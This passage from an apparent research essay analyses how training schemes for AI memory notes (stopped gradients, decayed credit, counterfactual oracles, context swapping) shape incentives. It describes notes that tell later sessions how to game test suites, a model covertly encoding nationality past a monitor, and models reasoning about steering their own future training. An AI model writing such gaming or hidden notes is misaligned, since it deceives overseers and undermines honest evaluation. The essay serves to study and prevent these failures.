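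Stopping the gradient also leaves the causal channel in place, so notes can still affect later sessions. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, consider a predictor whose forecasts influence the world, and call a forecast a fixed point if it is accurate once the predictor has made it. As their title indicates, stopping the gradient steers the predictor to such points, and some of them can be self-fulfilling. Notes can be self-fulfilling too, even without any reward for influence. If a note wrongly records that the user likes short answers, later sessions may give short answers, see no complaint, and write the same thing down again.

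### Habits that cross the cut

After credit is cut at the session boundary, the reader still trains on real notes. If the store contains a note on how to game the score, a session that follows it scores 0.90 and one that ignores it scores 0.50, so training teaches the reader to follow such notes. This training also changes the writer if one model does both jobs, but not if the writer has separate weights.

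The size of this effect has a simple expression. Let V(w, r) be the expected score of session 2 when weights w write the note and weights r read it. The full gradient has two parts, ∂V/∂w and ∂V/∂r, and the cut discards the first. But if w and r are the same numbers, a training step of η × ∂V/∂r moves the writer too. For a small step, the writer's movement alone changes session 2's score by

η × (∂V/∂w · ∂V/∂r),

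where the dot is the dot product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. In that case the writer gets better at raising later scores although nothing rewards it for doing so.

Demski allows that a network might learn to manipulate its data if the part that does the manipulating happened to be the part that benefits, but considers this a fragile coincidence. It may be less of a coincidence in a language model, where a general readiness to exploit test suites would help a reader act on a gaming note and also make the writer more likely to leave one, if only as a frank account of what worked last time. The code note fits Demski's argument better. A reader that has learned to exploit the suite when it sees the phrase would score even higher by exploiting it whether or not the phrase appeared, so the phrase should lose its meaning. Experimenters have nonetheless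 found learners that steer their later inputs even though their training gives no weight to later rewards, a failure that context swapping is meant to prevent.

An experiment on moral argument gives some evidence that training also affects masked text. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma model to argue about dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments, thinking before each one. The model then used the same weights to judge the arguments in pairs, and winning arguments earned more reward. The reward applied only to the words of the argument, and the thinking before it was masked.

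The thinking still changed, shrinking from 392 words to 265 while the arguments grew from 780 to 1,078. The reward can't have caused this directly, because higher-reward arguments tended to come with longer thinking. In a second run without the mask, the thinking grew by 47 percent. The masked run also applied a separate penalty to the thinking for drifting from the original model, but this didn't prevent the change.

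The model's judging also changed, though it received no reward for judging. When the order of two human-written arguments was swapped, it reversed its verdict in 29.9 percent of cases before training and 38.5 percent after. Its consistent verdicts agreed with human raters about as often as before. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each set-up only once, on one model size, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, masked notes are likely to change during training, and a designer can't tell from the reward how they will change. Giving the writer its own weights would prevent this change.

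### Why the empty note wins

If a separate writer's return leaves out S₂, the writer has no incentive to control later sessions, but it also has no reason to write the factual note. In the four-note example, every written note now has a return of −0.01 and the empty note has a return of 0, so the writer maximizes its return by writing nothing.

GRPO, a common method for training language models, can magnify a penalty as small as 0.01. It samples a group of attempts, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains one attempt with each of the four notes, and all four have the same score in session 1. The average is −0.0075 and the standard deviation is about 0.0043, so the empty note gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. A penalty of 1 would produce the same advantages. In practice,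 session 1's scores will usually vary, and that variation will remove most of the penalty's effect. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation in their training because it gives too much weight to prompts on which the rewards barely differ.

Masking the note entirely avoids the problem because the penalty then doesn't affect its words either. All four notes are tied, and the writer keeps its existing habits, apart from leakage through shared weights. Whether this is good enough depends on how well an untrained model takes notes and, judging by Li and colleagues' results with unrewarded summaries, on the task.

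### Shadow Memory and decayed credit

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, encountered the same difficulty while building a guard for AI agents. Some attacks consist of steps that look harmless individually, such as finding a document, looking up an outside contact, and emailing the document to that contact. Before each action, a memory manager therefore updates a short record of anything relevant to security, and a judge reads the record and approves or blocks the action. One 4-billion-parameter model does both jobs. The turns belong to a single task rather than separate sessions, but the manager, like the writer, has to select information that will be useful for later decisions.

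The obvious reward for an update is whether the judge's verdict in that same turn was correct. Wang and colleagues report that this makes the manager short-sighted in practice. It drops information that the current verdict doesn't need but a later one will, such as an early trace of an injected instruction that only becomes exploitable several turns on. They therefore give each update credit for later verdicts too, with less credit the further away they are:

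reward for the update at turn t = sum over k from t to T of γ^(k−t) × (1 if verdict k is correct, otherwise 0).

T is the last turn, and γ is the discount, which lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the verdict from the same turn counts.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Legitimate tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, no memory manager | 16.7 | 77.8 |
| Trained judge, untrained manager | 12.5 | 88.9 |
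| Both trained, γ = 0 | 12.5 | 94.4 |
| Both trained, γ = 0.25 to 0.5 | 8.3 | 94.4 |
| Both trained, γ = 0.99 | 16.7 | 83.3 |

This is weaker support for decayed credit than it looks. The attack rates in the table are all multiples of 1/24. If the test set had 24 attacks, the difference between 12.5 and 8.3 percent is a single attack. An untrained manager also did fairly well, so much of the benefit of keeping a record seems to come without any reward for how the manager writes it. And γ = 0 is not quite a cut at the boundary, because the judge reads each update in the turn that produced it. A note that nobody reads until session 2 would earn nothing at all. (It is still a closer comparison than MGPO's MYOPIC variant, which credited gains from later rewrites.)

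Whatever its benefits, decayed credit reopens the reward path. Applied to the four-note example, it makes the writer's reward γ × S₂ − 0.01:

| Note | γ = 0 | γ = 0.25 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.00 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Factual | −0.01 | 0.165 | 0.69 |
| Gaming | −0.01 | 0.215 | 0.89 |
| Code, reader trained alongside the writer | −0.01 | 0.228 | 0.94 |

Discounting shrinks all differences in later score by the same factor, so it can never move the factual note ahead of the gaming one. It can even make matters worse, because the gaming note becomes more attractive than silence once γ exceeds 0.025, but the factual note only once γ exceeds 0.05. A cautious developer who picks a value in between makes the gaming note the only one worth writing.

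The open path is probably less dangerous in the guard itself, because the trainer compares verdicts with labels that human checkers found 98.1 percent accurate, which leaves little to game. Wang and colleagues also apply the manager's reward only to the manager's words and the judge's reward only to the judge's words, and say that this eliminates reward hacking between the two. That claim seems too strong, because the manager's reward is computed from the judge's verdicts. The manager can still raise its reward by influencing the judge, and decayed credit is meant to reward it for doing so well.

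### A model that already cares about later sessions

Ending credit at the session boundary changes what training rewards, but a model may still have aims that training didn't reward. Demski notes that a system could respond myopically throughout training while having less myopic values. Hubinger replied that a system that pursues goals across episodes can still behave myopically, so training for myopia may select such a system.

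There is now some evidence of models thinking beyond the current episode. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes transcripts from routine tests of GLM-5.3, a language model, at the safety organisation Apollo Research. Occasionally the model reasoned that its output might become training data, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. Sometimes it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future and let that affect its choice. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the test environments didn't mention training or future models. In these transcripts the model appeared to think it was protecting the goals its developers intended, but the same reasoning could protect other goals.

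The tests did not involve a memory store, and reasoning about weight updates differs from writing notes. But for a model trying to steer its later behaviour, a note would be much more dependable than a training update it can only guess at. Cutting the reward path would do little to stop this. Since no later score counts for or against a note, the penalty for one that serves the model's own aims is at most 0.01, the same as for any other note. Outcome training might have eliminated such a note if it lowered later scores.

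Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. If they are right, a model could acquire it from ordinary training within single sessions, even if no reward crosses a session boundary. They recommend searching training transcripts for this kind of reasoning. A developer who cuts credit at the boundary has good reason to search the notes as well.

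## The counterfactual oracle: scoring as if the note had not been read

When credit ends at the session boundary, later scores don't count toward the writer's reward. A developer could instead count a later score but take it from a session that never saw the note. The idea comes from research on prediction, where a forecaster can be right either by predicting the outcome or by influencing it.

### Answers that nobody reads

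Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. Rewarding an oracle for accuracy gives it an incentive to give self-fulfilling answers. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a trusted system predicting that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The prediction itself may bankrupt the company, which would earn the system its full reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worse case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release it.

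Their remedy is to hide some answers at random. They call this an erasure event, E. After an erasure nobody ever sees the answer, but an automatic system waits for the real outcome, compares the two and pays the reward. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the quantity in question, and I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula that pays best on average when the answer equals the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − o)². Since only erased answers can earn anything, the oracle does best by stating what it expects F to be in a world where nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because whenever someone reads it the reward is already fixed at zero.

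Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If the public sees a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70 percent of what it would have been plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. If a company would earn 6 with no published prediction, the counterfactual oracle predicts 6, and publishing that makes the profit 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on answers that people do read would instead predict 10.5, which satisfies o = 4.2 + 0.6 × o and so comes exactly true once published. The counterfactual oracle's published prediction is off by 1.8, and this error is unavoidable if the oracle is not to steer the outcome. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones. The network also learned only from the erased episodes, so a trainer who erases one answer in twenty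 needs twenty episodes for each one the network learns from.

Everitt and colleagues draw the design as a twin network, an influence diagram with two copies of the world. In the actual copy, an arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer. The counterfactual copy has no such arrow, and the reward depends only on this copy and the answer, so no path runs from the answer through the world to the reward. A direct arrow still runs from the answer to the reward, because the scoring rule compares the answer with the outcome. Without that arrow, the oracle would have no incentive to be accurate. Everitt and colleagues expected this type of solution to work for incentive problems in many other settings.

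### Conditions, and a version without real erasures

The scheme works only for questions whose outcome someone can measure after an erasure. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useless unless somebody tests the treatment without having seen the answer. The automatic scorer must also be immune to manipulation, because it does see the answer.

A less obvious condition is that nobody may respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If people do this in the company example and read the second oracle's answer of 6, the profit becomes 7.8. A first oracle that anticipates this does best by answering 7.8. It is then predicting the effect of a prediction, which the design was supposed to rule out.

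*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) moves the erasures from the real world into a model. The system learns a model of the world from its records, then plans in an altered version in which people always see a blank screen. It picks the answer that scores best there and shows it to real people, so no real answer has to be erased. But because the records contain no blank screens, the system has to work out what people would do in a situation it has never observed. Holtman treats the random erasures of the original design as a form of exploration that supplies the missing data. Without those erasures, the system could use occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about this one as a blank screen would.

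### From answers to notes

Armstrong and O'Rourke did not have memory in mind, so this application of the counterfactual oracle is an inference. The note corresponds to the oracle's answer, and session 2 to the people who might read it. After session 1, the trainer sets the note aside and starts session 2 with a substitute memory, which could be an empty store, a fixed file, or notes by a writer the developer trusts. The score of that session counts toward the writer's reward. Other sessions may read the real note, but their scores don't count for the writer. This removes the control incentive over the store, even if some reader learns the code.

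The second-oracle condition has a close counterpart here. Suppose session 2 reads the note and writes its own, and the trainer removes only the original before session 3. The original can still raise session 3's score through whatever session 2 copied from it. The substitute must therefore exclude notes from every session the original could have influenced, as an empty store does.

Text can also persist outside the store. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much packaged instructions help AI agents, scores agents with memory off by default and lists what this requires. Each run gets a new workspace and never resumes an earlier session. Runs share no history, caches or memory, and nothing one run produces goes into the context of another. A trainer who wants session 2 to build on session 1's code can't give each session a new workspace, so a comment in a source file could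 serve as a note.

Yet that shared workspace is the best reason to count the later score at all. Session 2's score on a substitute memory doesn't depend on the note, so on average it contributes nothing to the update for the note's words, like the subtracted term in MGPO. If the note were the only thing connecting the two sessions, this design would use extra compute to do the same thing as cutting credit at the boundary. But if the bug fix in session 1 makes the new feature easier to build, the assistant earns credit for the fix but not for the note.

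### Substituting the memory or estimating the score

The trainer can get the score by running session 2 on the substitute, or by running it on the real memory and estimating what it would have scored on the substitute. Both methods have the same aim for the writer, but the reader practices using the substitute in the first and the real memory in the second.

The reader never practises using notes if sessions run on an empty store, and learns to use only one file if they run on a fixed one. Notes by a trusted writer are better, because the reader learns to act on good information and is never rewarded for following a gaming note or decoding a phrase. This should also reduce the leakage through shared weights. But after release the reader will meet its own system's notes, which it has never practised on. Estimation avoids that mismatch by giving the reader real notes throughout, including gaming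 notes, but the reader will learn to follow the gaming notes if it trains on its real scores.

Substitution takes no extra compute when the substituted run replaces the ordinary one. A trainer who wants both must run each later session twice. Substitution takes much more compute if the substitute has to be the memory that would have existed without one particular note, since the sessions in between might then have written different notes. In a chain of ten sessions, testing each of the first nine notes this way means rerunning every session after it, for a total of 45 reruns, whereas using an empty store takes nine. MGPO, the method of Tang and colleagues, avoids some of this computation by comparing stored versions of the memory without rerunning the writer, but a document of ten chunks still needs 65 runs of the reader, compared with 10 for plain outcome training.

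Estimation can be cheaper. A standard method multiplies session 2's real score by

(probability of its actions given the substitute memory) / (probability of its actions given the real memory).

If a gaming note makes the reader nine times as likely to hard-code the answers, each run that hard-codes them gets a weight of one ninth. The estimate is correct on average, provided that the reader has some chance of doing with the real memory anything it might have done with the substitute. But the weight for a long session is the product of thousands of such ratios, which can make the estimate too noisy to use.

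*HiMPO* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses another calculation that takes little compute, though for a different purpose. It computes the probability of the correct answer given the new memory and given the old one, without generating any new text, and credits the writer with the difference. Reward therefore still flows through what the writer writes, but a trainer could use the same calculation to estimate a score on substitute memory. The calculation is only modestly accurate. In tests on 250 recorded runs, undoing the memory update with the most credit lowered F1 by 3.0 points, against 1.1 for a random update, but the correlation between credit and actual effect across all updates was only 0.16.

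Random errors in the estimate would only slow training. Errors that depend on the note are more serious because they let reward flow through the note again. Suppose the estimator fails to remove 4 percent of a note's effect on the score. In the four-note example with a frozen reader, the gaming note then returns 0.506, the empty note 0.50 and the factual note 0.498. An estimator with this error acts just like decayed credit, and a small error can again leave the gaming note as the only one worth writing.

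### Why an unread note cannot earn a grade

Erasure stops the oracle's answer from affecting the outcome, but the answer still appears in the scoring rule, S(F, o). A prediction is right or wrong whether or not anyone reads it. If the trainer always substitutes the memory, the writer's reward is

R = (score of session 2 on the substitute memory) − (0.01 if there is a note),

and what the note says appears nowhere in it. There is no outcome to compare the note with, because helping a reader is all that a note is for. Keeping the note from the reader therefore removes the reward for helping along with the reward for misleading.

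If the substitute is an empty store, this is counterfactual evaluation, so the four-note example again ends at the empty note. It also ends there with a better substitute. If session 2 always receives the factual note from a trusted writer, every written note returns 0.69 and the empty note returns 0.70.

Checking whether notes are true would not fix the design, even though a statement such as "the tests need this database" is true or false whether or not anyone reads it. The gaming note in the example, "the suite checks only a handful of cases", is true, so it would pass. Accurate notes that no later session needs would also pass.

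*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a memory entry is useful by trying it out before storing it. The paper describes an assistant that hears a user ask for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague and records that the user is vegetarian. Three weeks later, it refuses to recommend a steakhouse for the user's birthday. To catch such entries, ConMem generates three future requests: one that the entry should help with, one that it should not affect, and one that changes the circumstances so that the entry could mislead. A model answers each request with and without the entry, and other model calls judge whether the entry made the answer better or worse.

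ConMem's decisions agreed with those of real users in 75.16 percent of 1,079 cases, only slightly more than the 72.2 percent that storing everything would have achieved. On a measure that gives equal weight to the two kinds of decision, ConMem scored 64.15 percent, and storing everything would score 50. A more important problem is that even this method has to let a model read the entry. Training a writer on the resulting verdicts would give it an incentive to influence the reader in the invented sessions and the judges.

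### What emptied memories cost

Researchers have recently run many sessions on substituted memory, but mostly to measure what memory contributes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, presents the standard comparison as performance with accumulated memory minus performance after a reset on a matched task. A positive difference is roughly what users would lose if a design led the writer to stop writing.

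*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of this kind. Its agents keep working notes in ordinary files because the program clears their context several times during a long task. At the first clearing, the experimenters continued the same run with its files intact, with the files emptied, or with another task's text in them. Emptying the files cut average success by 14.1 points, and substituting the wrong text cut it by 11.5. The agents had been trained to rely on these files to continue a task, so the loss from missing notes between separate tasks may well be smaller.

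Working without stored records can even improve performance. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of memory in robot-control models, found that success fell from 18.4 to 10.2 percent when one trained memory module kept its records. In another task, where the robot saw the relevant cue again anyway, clearing old records made no detectable difference.

Resets also appear in training. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) starts every training example with fresh memory, so a note from one example can't affect another. Within an example, the model still earns reward for the later effects of its memory. No published system seems to reward a model for writing a note with the score of a session that didn't read the note, unsurprisingly, since the model can't learn anything about writing notes from such a reward.

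### A separate signal for the writer

The obvious fix is to train the reader and the writer separately. The reader trains on notes from a trusted writer and earns the usual outcome reward, while the system's own writer learns from a signal that doesn't involve later scores. The writer can then still learn to write something, but no reward flows back to its notes.

How much a model needs a training signal for what it writes to memory seems to vary. When Luo and colleagues stopped training the actions that touched memory files, average success fell from 54.4 to 21.1 percent, close to the untrained model's 17.4. Li and colleagues saw a much smaller loss on bug fixes when they withheld reward from summaries. But Luo and colleagues' change also stopped the model from learning to read its files, so their result doesn't show how much rewarding the writing alone helps.

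In a follow-up, *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026), the same group replaced task reward with a teacher. The small model does the work and writes the notes, and a larger frozen model goes over the result word by word. The training signal for each word is

log q − log p,

where q is the probability that the teacher would have given the word at that point and p is the small model's own probability. Words that the teacher finds likelier become more probable. The signal for a note depends only on the text up to that point, so nothing that happens later can raise it.

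| Model | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 45.3 |
| Small model, trained on task reward | 54.2 |
| Small model, trained by the teacher | 64.6 |
| Teacher | 76.0 |

The averages cover five kinds of task, including six-session shopping tasks in which the transcript is cleared between sessions. The teacher also taught the small model everything else about the tasks, so the 10.4-point lead over task reward does not measure better notes. In a test that better isolates the notes, most of the gain disappeared when the trainers dropped the signal on words written to memory, but the average fell only to 63.3 when they dropped it on the same number of random words. A writer can evidently learn to write useful notes without any reward from later results.

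That experiment only partly fixes the problem, because the small model still reads its own notes during training. *Composing Independently Distilled Memory and Retrieval Policies for Long-Term Agents* (2026) separates the parts more fully. One copy of a small model learns to imitate how a leading model writes memories. Another copy learns, in a different environment, to imitate how the leading model searches for information. The finished system combines the two copies with a fixed reader, without further training. Because the parts never train together, they have no opportunity to develop a private code.

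A reader trained on another writer's notes should handle unfamiliar notes reasonably well. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) reports that memories built by one company's model remain useful to models from other companies. Training the reader may not even be worthwhile. In *MemLife* (2026), which studies memories of first-person video, training the reader improved accuracy on material like its training data but not on a second benchmark. Training only the writer improved accuracy on both.

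The writer will be about as trustworthy as its teacher. Suppose the teacher writes the factual note 80 percent of the time, the gaming note 5 percent and nothing 15 percent. A writer that copies this teacher exactly gives the user an average value of 0.655 in session 2, compared with 0.50 from an empty store. But if the teacher learned its own note-taking from later scores, it may tend to write the gaming note, and the writer will copy that tendency.

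## Context swapping: giving each session another system's memory

A trainer who runs later sessions on a substitute memory can train several systems side by side and give each session a note that another system wrote. A system then gains no reward from its own notes, but its later sessions still practise on notes much like those they will read after release. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) developed this method, called context swapping, for learners that influence their own future inputs.

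### Learners that change their own inputs

A news site might judge its recommender by how accurately it predicts what users will click. The recommender can score higher by making better predictions, or by driving away users with unpredictable tastes. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer near-collisions and so changes its own data in the way its designers want. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar loop in language models, whose outputs change the world and thereby affect their later outputs. A note that a model writes to its own memory is an especially direct case of this loop.

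Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. For a recommender that learns only from the current click, the incentive to drive users away is present but hidden, because training never connects a user's departure with the easier predictions that follow. A different training procedure could reveal it even with the same performance measure. The recommender might still not pursue it, for example because it can't work out which articles drive people away.

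In these terms, cutting credit at the session boundary hides the incentive to steer later sessions. A note that helps a later session game its score still raises that score, so any part of the training set-up that responds to the score could reveal the incentive again.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

To see which training methods keep an incentive hidden, Krueger and colleagues built environments so simple that a learner would be expected to pursue any incentive it had discovered. One is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent's opponent is its own previous move:

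| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward and takes 1 off the next one, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with REINFORCE and a discount of zero, so that later rewards carried no weight, and the agents learned to defect. This was the intended result, because a cooperating agent would give up current reward to improve its own future inputs.

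They then added population-based training, a method from *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) that trains many learners in parallel. In this version, every T training steps, the trainer replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still trained with a discount of zero, but when the population was large and T was small, the learners often learned to cooperate with their future selves.

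A prediction task gave similar results. The learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is no longer random in the next round. This raises expected squared error by at least 0.25 in the current round but makes the next round easier. Learners didn't exploit this under ordinary training, but often did under population-based training.

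One reason is that copying favours learners that do well over a longer period than their own training takes into account. But agents cooperated even when T was 1 and the trainer compared only a single round's reward. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. Agent A starts defecting and earns 1/2, so the trainer copies it over another agent, B. In the next round, B defects after its predecessor's cooperation and earns 1/2, while A defects after its own defection and earns −1/2. Under the same rules, both earn −1/2 in the third round, and the trainer has replaced both with cooperators by the end of the fifth. Defecting raises an agent's reward for one round, but if the agent keeps defecting, its earlier defection lowers its reward in later rounds. The trainer can select against defectors without adding up rewards over time, because an agent's present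 policy is a good guide to its previous move.

This correlation can mislead a single learner too. Q-learning estimates the reward for each action from experience and usually chooses the action with the higher estimate. If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that has mostly been cooperating has mostly experienced cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0. When it switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 once and −1/2 for each defection after that, so its estimate for defecting soon falls. Even with a discount of zero, Q-learning agents kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of the first five runs, and mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs overall. Krueger and colleagues started these agents in the cooperative state with one artificial memory of defecting after a defection.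 Without a start like this, the agents always learned to defect.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), prove that learners of this type can settle only on a policy whose actions are the best available *given* that policy. In this game that means always defecting. The cooperating agents hadn't settled, since their estimates for the two actions hovered together around −0.07, and the behaviour persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. (The proof assumes that random exploration fades away, whereas these agents kept exploring a tenth of the time, so it applies only loosely.)

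### Rotating the learners

Context swapping trains N learners in N copies of the environment. At step t, learner i acts in environment

(i + t) mod N,

so after every step each learner moves along one place, and the last goes round to the first. It collects its reward before moving, and the next learner inherits whatever it did to the environment. If N is larger than T, no learner returns to an environment before the trainer next compares them.

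In the example with five agents, A now earns 1/2 for defecting and moves to an environment where the previous agent cooperated, so it can earn 1/2 again. A cooperator takes over the environment A left behind and earns −1. The trainer therefore replaces cooperators with copies of defectors, and defection spreads through the population.

With swapping, cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, and none of the Q-learning agents ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with T = 1, where agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Early returns can't be the cause, because N was larger than T. In such a small population, copying may sometimes by chance leave every learner with the same policy, so the trainer has no defector to select.

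Swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate with copies of the most accurate. Copying improved accuracy, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Swapping made no significant difference to the speed or size of these changes. Without copying, swapping mainly slowed learning.

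Krueger and colleagues attribute the problem to differences between the environments. The 20 audiences start out identical but drift apart, so a recommender that has adapted to one may be wrong for the next. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) found that, in the same simulation, swapping reduced drift at first but increased it later. It adds that learners eventually return to environments they have already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. Returning matters little in the prisoner's dilemma, where a move affects only the next round, but a recommender that returns to an audience after 20 steps can still benefit from tastes it helped to narrow.

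### Swapping notes

Krueger and colleagues did not study memory stores, so this setup is an inference from their method. Several runs of the coding assistant could work on copies of the same project. Each run would write a note after session 1 and start session 2 with a note from a different run. The score for session 2 would go to the run that earned it, not the run that wrote the note.

This last step is easy to get wrong. If the score goes to the note's writer instead, the writer still has an incentive to influence the reader, even though the reader is a different system. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found this when they rewarded one model according to how well a second, frozen model did with the first model's summaries of loan applications. The first model learned to convey applicants' nationality through the tone of its summaries, even though a monitor was checking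 for references to nationality.

With the scores assigned correctly, no assistant can raise its own reward by influencing another assistant's session. The four-note example shows what this does to useful notes. The table gives one assistant's return, depending on what it writes and what note it receives:

| Own note | Receives no note | Receives factual note | Receives gaming note |
|---|---|---|---|
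| Empty | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Factual | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Gaming | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.89 |

Writing nothing scores highest in every column. Two assistants that both write factual notes get 0.69 each, but either can gain 0.01 by stopping, and if both stop, each gets 0.50. Swapping therefore makes note-writing another prisoner's dilemma. The method works by teaching learners to defect, and defecting here means writing no notes, whether helpful or harmful.

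The notes also have to make sense in another run's project. Suppose one run fixes the bug by changing the database and another by rewriting the tests. A note about which database the tests need may be true in the first project and false in the second. The runs have diverged in the same way as the simulated audiences, and a reader that keeps receiving such notes could learn to ignore all notes.

### Other people's preferences

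Swapping is even less suitable for notes about a particular user. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much agents benefit from sharing memories across users. Their system, ShareMem, shares procedures for doing tasks but keeps each user's preferences separate. The results below are for Qwen 3.6-27B, one of the four models tested. VitaBench 2.0 measures success at personalized delivery, travel and similar tasks, and MemoryCode measures how well a model follows coding instructions from earlier sessions.

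| Memory available to the agent | VitaBench 2.0 (%) | MemoryCode (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.96 | 2.58 |
| User's own preferences | 26.93 | 59.84 |
| Own preferences and procedures | 26.93 | 66.41 |
| The same, plus other users' procedures | 29.10 | 69.32 |
| The same, plus other users' procedures and preferences | 25.90 | 67.38 |

Most of the benefit comes from the user's own preferences. Adding other people's procedures helps a little more, but adding their preferences lowers the scores, even though the agent still has the user's own preferences and treats the others only as hints. Swapping would remove the user's own preferences entirely. Hu and colleagues didn't test that, but it could plausibly eliminate most of the difference between the first two rows.

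A developer could swap notes about procedures and leave notes about preferences with their users, but reward would then still flow through the preference notes. A note about gaming the reward can easily be written as a preference, such as that this user is happy with hard-coded answers. It would be better to run several sessions in parallel with the same simulated user and swap notes only among those sessions. Swapping real users' notes would also be a privacy risk. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes work that traced leaks between users to a shared memory search that returned other users' entries.

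### Copies that serve each other

Krueger and colleagues' learners had separate weights, but language model developers usually sample many attempts from a single model and use them all to update the same weights. An assistant in a swapping scheme would therefore often read notes written by an exact copy of itself.

An ordinary policy gradient doesn't reward copies for helping one another, because each attempt's score depends on a note that another attempt wrote. But if the trainer subtracts the group's average score, as GRPO does, it slightly penalizes an attempt for helping another in its group. If a note raises another attempt's score by δ in a group of K attempts, the group average rises by δ/K and the writer's advantage falls by the same amount. In a group of eight, before any rescaling, the writer's advantage falls by 0.20/8 = 0.025 for the factual note and 0.40/8 = 0.05 for the gaming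 note. For the factual note, this is more than twice what the writer already loses by writing it. The trainer can avoid this extra penalty by exchanging notes only between groups that have separate averages.

The incentive returns if the trainer rewards every attempt with the group's average score instead of its own. Each writer's reward then depends partly on how its note affects the others' scores, and a note that helps them game the scoring raises that reward more than a factual one does.

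Identical copies might also cooperate without being trained to. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* mentions that an agent that values only immediate reward could still have longer-term incentives through acausal trade. In acausal trade, agents that can't affect each other cooperate because each expects the other to reason as it does. A model that knows its notes go to an exact copy has unusually good reason to expect this. This worry is speculative, and swapping notes doesn't protect against it.

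### Choosing checkpoints by long-run results

The incentive is more likely to return through the developer's choices. Even if later scores never affect a note during training, the developer still has to choose among prompts, settings and checkpoints (saved versions of the weights). The natural test is to run each candidate through a long series of sessions with its own memory and keep the one with the highest average score. In the four-note example, the developer would choose a checkpoint that always writes the gaming note, even if that behavior had arisen by chance.

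Researchers already select whole memory systems in a similar way. *MemEvolve* (2025) starts each candidate design with an empty memory, which fills up as the system works through a batch of tasks. It then ranks the designs by task success, token use and speed, keeps the best, and creates variants of them. In *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026), a model writes new memory designs as program code, building on earlier ones that performed well. Selection like this could favour a design that prompts the model to record how its work is graded, even if nobody updates the model's weights.

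This effect grows with the amount of selection. Krueger and colleagues found that larger populations and more frequent copying made agents cooperate more, so choosing once among five checkpoints should be much less risky than copying the winners hundreds of times. Rare habits are also hard to select for. A checkpoint that writes the gaming note in 2 percent of sessions and nothing in the rest gains only about 0.008 in average score, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide.

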